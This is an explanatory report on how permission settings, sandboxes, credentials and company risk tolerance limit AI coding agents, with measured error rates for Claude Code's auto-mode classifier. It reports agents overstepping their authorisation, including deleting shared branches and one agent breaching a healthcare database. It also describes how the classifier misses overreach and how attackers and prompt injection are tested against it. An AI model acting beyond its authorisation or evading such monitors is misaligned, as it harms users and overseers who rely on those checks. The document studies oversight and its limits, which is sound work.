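# How company risk tolerance and permission settings limit the autonomy of AI agents

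## What an AI agent is allowed to do, and who decides

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it run code, edit files, send messages or operate other software. A chatbot without tools only returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent changes things directly, so whoever runs one must decide how much it may do without a person checking. This allowance is the agent's granted autonomy. It depends on configuration as well as the model, so the same model can ask permission before every edit on one computer and work unattended for hours on another.

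Power users, the individuals who use agents heavily, set their own agents' permissions. In a company, administrators can set permissions for the whole workforce, and they have customers, lawyers and auditors to consider. If companies restrict their agents more than individuals do, people who believe they are using the same AI may see it behave quite differently.

### One task, six tool calls

Suppose a programmer opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and types "fix the failing tests". According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Each step is a tool call, a single action the agent requests through one of its tools.

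The model requests actions but does not carry them out. Each request names a tool and what to do with it. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses in its next step. According to Anthropic, this loop ends when the model produces output with no tool call. A quick question takes one or two rounds, while a large code reorganisation can take dozens of calls.

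Once Claude Code is running in a folder, it can use any command that the programmer could use. Its file edits are easy to undo because the software copies each file before the agent edits it. The software makes no such copy before the agent acts on remote systems, such as a company's database or live website.

### Four limits

When an agent requests an action, a permission prompt asks a person to approve or refuse it before the agent carries it out. A permission mode determines which actions need approval, and from whom or what. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent reads freely but asks before it edits a file or runs a command. Three of the six steps above would therefore wait for an answer, unless the programmer had already put the test command on a list of permitted commands. Auto-approve settings let actions go ahead without a person approving each one. They include auto mode, in which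 a second AI model allows or blocks risky actions, and bypass mode, which removes the approval step for all but a few actions, such as commands that delete critical folders.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* distinguishes approval, which determines whether the agent asks before an action, from isolation, which determines what the action can reach once it runs. On a user's own computer, OpenAI's coding agent Codex has no network access by default and can normally write only to the folder it is working in, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Within those limits, it can fix the failing tests without asking, but it has to ask if the repair requires a package from the internet. A user can also turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox, so an agent that never asks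 may still be closely confined.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and login tokens an agent uses to access other systems. The security rule for granting them is least privilege, which means a person or program gets only the access its task needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private code repository. The agent may inspect the code, run approved tests and open a draft change for review. If text in the repository instructs the agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test, repository rules should block the unsafe changes. The agent is also allowed to propose a fix but not to merge it, so a bad proposal stays out of the live product.

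Having a credential also doesn't settle what an agent may do with it. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody assigned it to do.

Managed settings let an organisation's administrators fix, for all its users, the approval rules, sandbox and logins that users would otherwise choose for themselves. A sample file in Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* stops Claude Code from reading files that hold secrets, turns off bypass mode, and makes the program ignore users' own permission rules.

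OpenAI applies all four limits to its own staff's use of Codex. According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), Codex must work inside a sandbox, but a reviewing AI model can approve low-risk requests to go beyond it. Logins tie the agent to the company's own workspace, and users cannot override the administrators' requirements. The network rules allow expected destinations, block some others, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

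### Ability, permission and use

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from its capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a good deal of autonomy if it runs in the background all day unsupervised.

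ExxonMobil's approval process separates what an AI agent can do from what it may do. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate each of the company's agents on two five-step scales, one for capability and one for permission. One agent, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, is at the fourth level of capability because it can plan and carry out the whole repair from a general instruction. The company deploys it only at the third level of permission, where a person monitors it and approves consequential steps, because a badly judged repair could corrupt the systems that depend on the data.

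A second agent helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It can act under supervision, but ExxonMobil limits it to advice because its conclusions are hard to check against an outside record and a wrong choice of equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down the well. A company picked these two deployments to illustrate its own method, so they provide little evidence of how common such restraint is. They do show that a large firm decided, for stated reasons, to use less autonomy than its software could support.

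People may use an agent for less than it can do and less than it is permitted to do. For example, an agent might be able to carry out a four-hour database migration from start to finish, but a programmer's employer lets it only write and test the migration code and requires a person to run the migration. The programmer, out of habit, gives it only ten-minute bug fixes. A colleague who saw only those fixes would underestimate what the employer permits, and would underestimate the agent's ability even more.

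Measurements of real use support this, though they are hard to compare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares the evaluator METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate, to the median of about 45 seconds that Claude Code works before it stops. METR's estimate is based on human working time in tests with no real consequences, while the median measures Claude Code's own running time, and many requests need no more than that. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models could handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice.

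Limits on an agent's permissions also need to be enforced. O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while conducting research, well outside its intended scope. A sandbox or a missing credential can remove an agent's ability to do something, while an instruction only tells the agent not to do it.

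### Risk tolerance

How tightly to set the four limits depends on how much possible loss someone will accept in pursuit of a goal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which is now under revision. In that framework, *Framing Risk* (2023) treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". A NIST glossary includes a narrower definition that is more useful here, because it covers only the risk that remains after the organisation has responded to it. Under that definition, a company can give an agent more autonomy without raising its risk tolerance, provided that a better sandbox has reduced the remaining risk.

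NIST describes who chooses an organisation's risk tolerance but doesn't recommend a particular level. According to its *AI RMF Core* (2023), governing authorities, such as a board of directors, can determine the risk tolerance, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and management turns those decisions into policies and technical controls. The programmer with the failing tests is at the end of this chain and may never have met the people who set the risk tolerance.

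Individuals who use an agent on their own decide for themselves what it may do. OpenAI tells Codex users to configure the sandbox, approvals and network access "based on your risk tolerance". Users with this freedom can still be cautious. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in 2025 that he had not seen convincing enough documentation of coding agents' built-in sandboxes to trust them. He passed on Anthropic's advice to run Claude Code without permission prompts only in a container with no internet access.

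### Why the same agent can deserve different settings

In this invented example, an agent takes 2,000 actions a week, or 104,000 a year, and 1 in 50,000 does harm, which makes 2.08 harmful actions a year. An individual who runs the agent loses $500 each time, perhaps from spending an afternoon restoring files. In a company, the same mistake reaches a shared database and costs $200,000 in repairs, lost sales and notices to customers. Multiplying the number of harmful actions by the cost of each gives an expected loss of $1,040 a year for the individual and $416,000 for the company.

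Whether human approval is worth requiring depends on what it costs. Suppose a person who checks the agent's risky actions would catch nine in ten of the harmful ones, and the checking takes three hours a week at $100 an hour.

| | Individual | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions a year | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Loss from each | $500 | $200,000 |
| Expected yearly loss without approval | $1,040 | $416,000 |
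| Yearly loss that approval prevents | $936 | $374,400 |
| Yearly cost of approval | $15,600 | $15,600 |

Approval prompts would cost the individual and the company $15,600 each. The individual sensibly turns them off because they would save only $936, while the company sensibly keeps them because they would save $374,400. The prompts are worth their cost only when each harmful action would cause a loss of more than about $8,300.

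Nobody knows an agent's true rate of harm very precisely, but in this example both choices would still be right even if the estimate were far off. The individual is right to skip approval unless the rate is above about 1 in 3,000, and the company is right to require it unless the rate is below about 1 in 1.2 million. The size of each loss matters more, and a company can reduce it. If a sandbox and narrower credentials limited the loss from each accident to $5,000, approval would prevent only $9,360 in losses a year, and the company would also do better without the prompts.

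Averages also don't show how irregularly the harm occurs. At this rate, an agent takes a harmful action about once every 25 weeks, and if the accidents are independent, about one agent in eight goes a year without one. A power user who has had no accidents in six months has therefore learned little about the danger. A company with 1,000 such agents would have about 40 accidents a week. A small firm that would close after a single $200,000 loss has reason to pay more than the expected loss to avoid it.

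So far, the same party has received the savings and paid for the mistakes, but inside a company these are often different people. A programmer who turns the prompts off gets three hours back each week, while the employer bears the $416,000 cost, so programmers left to themselves would choose settings too loose for the company. If the security office is blamed for every accident and gets no credit for the hours saved, it has reason to favor prompts even when they cost $15,600 and prevent $936 in losses, and it might choose settings that are too tight.

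Managed settings let the security office decide what an agent may do, but OpenAI's enterprise guide warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push users toward less governed alternatives. One result is that employees use AI tools for work without their employer's permission, which is often called shadow AI. An agent on a private account may not be subject to any of the limits that administrators set.

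The arithmetic gives companies a reason to grant their agents less autonomy than individuals do. If they do, it could distort opinions of what AI can do, because an employee whose agent stops at every step may mistake the employer's caution for a weakness in the model. It could also shift accidents from large companies to individuals, small firms and unapproved use, although the most damaging ones may still come from approved agents with access to important systems. Caution inside OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own agents do a growing share of the work, could also slow the automation of AI research.

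## Claude Code: from asking for every action to automatic review

The invented company in the cost comparison kept its permission prompts because we assumed that a person would catch nine in ten harmful actions. Tests of Claude Code suggest that people catch far fewer. In 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's default so that a second AI model reviews risky actions instead of the user. The change reached individuals and Team plans in August and Enterprise customers about six weeks later.

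### Permission modes and rules

Anthropic offers six permission modes in Claude Code.

| Mode | What runs without asking | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Sensitive work, unfamiliar code |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing and common file commands inside the working folder | Code the user will look over afterwards |
| Plan | Reading and exploring, with no edits until the user approves a plan | Studying code before changing it |
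| Auto | Everything the second AI model doesn't block | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Only actions approved in advance (Claude Code refuses the rest) | Automated scripts |
| Bypass | Almost everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines |

Users can adjust a mode with rules. An allow rule lets matching actions run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks matching actions in every mode, including bypass.

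Many Claude Code users had stopped reviewing the riskiest actions before Anthropic changed the default, often by writing very broad allow rules. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) by June 2026. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a script can also delete files or send data. It also found that 62% had either used bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

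Even in Manual mode, a user can let commands run without prompts inside a sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Anthropic built auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise turn the prompts off.

### How auto mode decides

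Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a fixed sequence of checks for each action in auto mode. Claude Code first applies the user's and the company's rules, but it ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, since those would let the most dangerous commands skip review. Narrow rules, such as one that allows the test command, still apply.

Actions that only read information then go ahead, as do edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse with version control. Sensitive locations, such as the folders that hold the project's version history and Claude Code's own settings, are exceptions. An agent fixing a failing test can therefore read and edit the source files without review.

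Most other actions go to the second AI model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. These actions include shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder and launching helper agents. The classifier first decides yes or no quickly, without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Actions that pass this first stage run. If the classifier flags an action, it examines the same material again in a second stage and reasons step by step before deciding.

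The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, which protects it from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. A separate check scans that material and warns the agent about suspicious passages. However, these omissions mean that if the agent asks to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's name in a list or made it up.

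Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete a batch of them. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. By default, the classifier also blocks actions such as releasing software to customers, deleting cloud storage in bulk and sending sensitive data outside the project. It lets the agent install software packages that the project already lists.

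When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. If no one is there to answer, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with what it can still do.

### What an administrator can fix

A company can choose the mode in which its employees' sessions start, but an employee can switch to another mode unless the administrator disables it. To require approval from a person, a company would have to disable auto mode and bypass mode, which Anthropic lets administrators do, and make Claude Code ignore employees' own allow rules. If those rules stayed in effect, an employee could stay in Manual mode and still allow every Python script to run without approval.

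A company that allows auto mode can configure what the classifier trusts. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the classifier initially trusts only the working folder and the online repositories connected to it. It may therefore block routine work, such as writing to the team's own cloud storage, until someone lists that storage as trusted. Administrators write these entries in ordinary prose, along with two kinds of prohibition. A hard denial blocks an action even if the user requests it, while a soft denial allows the action if the user specifically requests it or an exception covers it.

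Employees can't delete the company's entries, but they can add exceptions, which can override the company's soft denials. A company that never wants an agent to touch its production database should therefore use a hard denial or, better, a deny rule, which Claude Code applies before it runs the classifier. A company could also use an ask rule to require a person's approval whenever the agent uploads code to a shared repository, and leave other decisions to auto mode.

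### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. A false alarm usually means the agent has to retry once, so at this rate most work is undisturbed.

The second stage also increased the share of dangerous actions that got through. Anthropic tested 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee authorised. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of them, while the two stages together missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate for the two together could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 1.8% to 5.7%.

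In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) suggests that stating more clearly what the user has authorised would make these checks more reliable.

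The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. They leave out overreach that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a classifier to detect. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a substantial improvement on bypass mode but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the classifier by inserting dangerous actions into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

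### The test with 1,053 people

Few people check every action carefully, according to evidence Anthropic published in August. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

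Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. These figures imply that both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
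| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught nearly everything that the testers caught. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers refused only about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed.

These testers may have been less careful than programmers are at work, because they used an environment built for the study and had no code or customers of their own at risk. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were meant to be obvious. The study can't show how these influences balance out. It is good evidence that many people approve obviously dangerous commands when they face a long series of prompts, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often a database engineer would notice a threat to the company's own database.

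The study also didn't measure false alarms, which a fair comparison needs because a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic's 0.4% false-alarm rate from March suggests that auto mode didn't achieve its score by blocking indiscriminately, but that rate comes from a different set of actions and an earlier version of the system.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a likely explanation for the fall, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who approved prompts without reading them may have reached the fiftieth prompt more often, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

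### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic interprets the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading. It points out that users do reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because an attentive user would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every action were safe. A user may, however, reject a harmless plan because it takes an unsuitable approach or leaves something out. The comparison between action prompts and plans still shows that people are willing to object when Claude Code asks them about something they can easily judge.

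Independent research supports the idea of approval fatigue more directly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others. The sample wasn't representative and the behaviour was self-reported, but the developers had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

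Part of the problem is that prompts can be unclear about what the user is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on a setting that approved everything, and in 31 the user approved a prompt that didn't make the consequences clear. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains, so even an attentive user might still approve it.

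*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. Software that learns from past approvals could permanently allow actions that a programmer approved only because they were tired.

### Harm and output in real use

Anthropic also had an AI model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that allowed this use of their data. The model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

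These percentages don't give the risk of an ordinary session, because they cover only the sessions that Anthropic's systems flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 3,000 of the auto mode sessions. At Anthropic's rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm among these sessions whenever its sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones. That could happen if the systems flag dangerous attempts that auto mode has already stopped. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of sessions in each group.

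Users also chose their own mode at the time. People who worked on live databases may have kept manual approval because their work was dangerous, and a mistake there would more easily count as serious. Some manual sessions may have used older, less reliable models that auto mode doesn't support. Auto mode sessions may last longer, which would bias the comparison against auto mode by giving each session more chances to go wrong. The result fits with the test on paid testers, but it doesn't establish that switching to auto mode cuts serious accidents by more than half.

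The same problem affects Anthropic's claim about output. Among Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes proposed for review). Programmers who already relied heavily on agents had the most to gain from switching, and they may have been submitting more changes beforehand. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep going without asking clarifying questions, so fewer permission prompts may explain only part of any increase. The number of pull requests doesn't show how useful the changes were or how much correction they needed. Some gain is plausible because an agent that needn't wait for approval can work overnight, but the 25% figure doesn't measure how much output a company loses by requiring manual approval.

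### The rollout by plan

Auto mode began as a research preview for Team plans on 24 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It reached the individual Pro plan in the week of 18–22 May (Anthropic, 2026) and became generally available on 10 July. From 14 August, it was the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already chosen another default kept it.

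Enterprise customers, and companies that use Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, still had to opt in, because Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review the change. For about six weeks, Claude Code's defaults were more cautious for companies than for individuals. An individual subscriber who had never opened the settings got automatic review, while an employee on an Enterprise plan had to approve actions one at a time unless the company had opted in.

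That difference had mostly disappeared by the end of September. On 28 September, Anthropic made auto mode the default on every plan and provider for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code (Anthropic, 2026). It was still the default in late November unless a user or administrator had chosen another mode. In organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, sessions still start in Manual mode, although employees can switch. Companies on older versions of Claude Code keep the earlier defaults.

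When a company uses manual approval, it is now usually because someone there chose it. Companies that never made a choice may have inaccurate security policies. Hightower, who writes a newsletter on agent software, pointed out in August that if a company's security controls say "the developer approves each action", the new default makes that statement false.

### Codex puts the sandbox first

Flowhat Blog's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for its sandbox and for approvals. Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks for permission before going outside it. The user can approve a single request or grant broader permission for the session. In the Auto-review setting, an AI model reviews these requests instead of the user. Codex's Full Access is the closest equivalent to Claude Code's bypass mode.

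Claude Code's auto mode doesn't require a sandbox, although Anthropic recommends one for additional protection. By default, it therefore relies more on the classifier's judgment, while Codex relies more on technical limits. Other products restrict agents less than either. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenCode has no operating-system-level sandbox and by default allows nearly everything inside the project folder.

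Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare how well Claude Code and Codex resist prompt injection. Its researchers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. In Codex, 42 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review and 137 with Full Access. Recent Claude models resisted nearly as well in bypass mode, where about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded, so most of Claude's advantage in this test came from the models rather than from auto mode. The researchers used their own browser connection instead of the companies' products, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

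In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He described an attack he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to run a harmless-sounding program before the tests, and that program sends out all the data it can find. A sandbox without network access would keep the data from leaving even if the classifier approved the command. In March, he had said he trusted fixed limits on files and networks much more than an AI model's judgment.

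### Is manual approval safer in a company?

The table applies the error rates from Anthropic's tests to the company in the earlier cost comparison, which changes the result. Without any review, the company's agents would cause $416,000 in losses a year, and paying a person to check risky actions would cost $15,600. The table leaves out auto mode's running costs and assumes that every harmful action costs the same.

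| Reviewer | Harmful actions caught | Loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful person | 90% | $374,400 | $358,800 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | $56,576 | $40,976 |
| Tester after 50 prompts | 5% | $20,800 | $5,200 |
| Auto mode, planted commands | 89% | $370,240 | $370,240 |
| Auto mode, real overreach | 83% | $345,280 | $345,280 |

Manual approval is still better than no review here, even with a very tired reviewer. It is worth choosing over auto mode only if the reviewer stays careful and the less favourable estimate of auto mode's accuracy is correct. If employees behave like the testers, manual approval gives the company slower work and more accidents than auto mode. An engineer working on a live system probably does better than the testers did, but nobody has measured by how much.

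The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks altogether. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Gusto says that about 10% of its session transcripts included a blocked action, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and each session had 26 of them, about 10% of sessions would include at least one blocked action.

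Other companies have moved in the same direction. Garner Health, for example, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. These cases show that companies can also use central settings to give agents more autonomy, but Anthropic chose these customers as success stories, so they aren't evidence of what most companies do.

A company can use different kinds of review for different actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Ask rules can send those few actions to a person while auto mode handles the rest, and a sandbox can limit the damage when both fail. Someone who sees three important requests a day can probably give each one more attention than a tester on the fiftieth prompt. This arrangement is also close to what developers told Wu and colleagues they wanted before granting more autonomy. More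 than half of their answers called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible.

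## Insurers, courts and security agencies: why companies hold back

In the earlier comparison, one harmful action cost the individual $500 and the company $200,000. Much of that difference comes from outside the company. Customers and business partners rely on the systems its agents work on, and can demand compensation. Regulators can add fines, and the company's suppliers and insurers may refuse to share the cost.

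### How a loss reaches the company

According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, no jurisdiction treats agents as legal persons, and the law attributes their actions to their owners. If an agent copying a customer database puts 10,000 people's records on a public web page, the customers can sue the company but not the agent. The same rule applies to promises an agent makes. In one hypothetical case, an agent authorized to write on behalf of an insurance claims adjuster sends out a legally binding settlement.

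An individual whose agent deletes their own photographs has nobody to compensate, but they lose that protection if the agent handles other people's data. A freelancer whose agent publishes a client's records could face the same claim as a large company, with far less money to pay it.

The company might try to recover its loss from the agent's supplier, but software contracts commonly cap what the supplier owes, often at one year's fees, and leave the customer responsible for how it uses the product. If the company pays $30,000 a year for its agents and loses $200,000, a cap of one year's fees would leave it to bear at least $170,000, even if the supplier was at fault. The company may also have promised its own customers that it will keep their data confidential or their service running. Individual subscribers often accept similar caps but have usually made no such promises.

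Regulators may also fine the company. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, failing to secure personal data can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The regulation doesn't apply to people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes.

Insurance would normally pay for some of this, but policies written before agents existed may not fit the way agents cause harm. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes a company that lets an agent into its network to repair security weaknesses. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. Most cyber policies are written for security events such as unauthorised access, but here the company deliberately gave the agent access.

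### Exclusions

Until recently, insurers paid for AI losses under ordinary policies because those policies didn't exclude them. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" and that insurers have begun to end it. One faulty AI system can produce thousands of identical claims at once, and insurers have few past losses on which to base prices.

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which most US general liability insurers base their policies. These policies cover businesses against outsiders' claims for injury and damage. In January 2026 the office introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The form defines generative AI as a trained machine-learning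 system that can create content or responses, including text and code. This definition includes the models inside today's agents.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance, wrote their own exclusions, and that US regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. AIG also sought approval for exclusions, according to Life Insurance International. In July, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Insurance Journal that more insurers were filing to use the Verisk forms (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Insurers can choose whether to add an approved exclusion to a policy, so these filings don't show how many companies have lost cover.

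The exclusions also matter less for coding agents than their wording suggests. The standard general liability form doesn't count electronic data as tangible property, so it generally wouldn't have paid for a deleted database even without them. The exclusions are more likely to affect a company whose agent controls machinery or publishes something defamatory. For most software agents, the important policies are cyber insurance and professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a firm's services.

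Cyber insurers have mostly continued to cover AI losses and clarified their policy wording, according to Claims Journal. QBE says its cyber policies still pay when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. But the Financial Times saw draft terms from QBE and Beazley that would limit payouts for certain AI losses to roughly 10% of a policy's value, Life Insurance International reports. Beazley said it was still developing its amendments and hadn't added them to any active policy, while QBE said it was "not retreating" from AI risks.

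John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. A broad exclusion also applies however careful a company is. The Verisk definition does not distinguish between software that drafts an email and an agent that can move money, and a company that sandboxes its agents well loses the same cover as one that runs them in bypass mode.

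### What insurers of agents ask for

Companies can buy separate AI liability policies from Munich Re and from startups such as Armilla and Corgi. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, these policies have coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million and cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest deployments will need limits ten to a hundred times higher.

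Insurers that offer this cover have a reason to examine permission settings. Trout and colleagues list questions that an underwriter, who decides whether to insure a risk and at what price, may need to ask. These include whether the agent recommends actions or carries them out, what it can access, how much a person oversees it, and how often that person overrides it. If the person rarely overrides the agent, they could be approving everything. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* reports that insurers are also looking at least privilege and at safeguards that apply before an agent acts.

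Underwriters may also ask whether staff know the "rule of two", which says an agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing material from untrusted sources, reading private data, and either communicating externally or making significant internal changes. An agent that reads incoming emails and customer records should therefore be unable to send messages. If an attacker emails it instructions to forward the records, it can't. Because the rule limits an agent's abilities, a company can follow it without having anyone approve individual actions.

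Some insurance policies depend on certification. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company publishes a standard for agents called AIUC-1. According to LatticeFlow AI, one of the standard's controls limits an agent's access and actions to those that fit its stated purpose, and another requires the company to control who can access and administer the AI system. Neither control, as worded, requires a person to approve each action. The Cloud Security Alliance says that a company seeking certification fixes any gaps in its controls, the agent is tested for problems such as prompt injection and unsafe tool calls, and an auditor then reviews the evidence. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, says it was the first company to insure voice agents under a policy backed by this standard.

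Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula that would put a value on such controls:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. The system factor reflects the agent's design and safeguards, and the accumulation factor covers the risk that many customers suffer losses at once. In an invented example, the expected loss is $30,000, the accumulation factor is 1.2, the profit margin is 10%, and the system and sector factors are 1, so the premium is $40,000. If a sandbox and narrower credentials reduce the system factor to 0.7, the premium falls to $28,000. Those controls save the company money if they cost less than $12,000 a year, even before it counts any losses of its own that they would prevent.

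Insurers don't yet price agents this precisely. Three of the paper's authors, including Trout, work for the company behind AIUC-1. Insurance renewals can still prompt a company to review its settings. According to Virima's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Cyber Insurance*, the broker Acrisure London Wholesale told other brokers to discuss AI governance with their clients before renewal.

### Who answers for what an AI does

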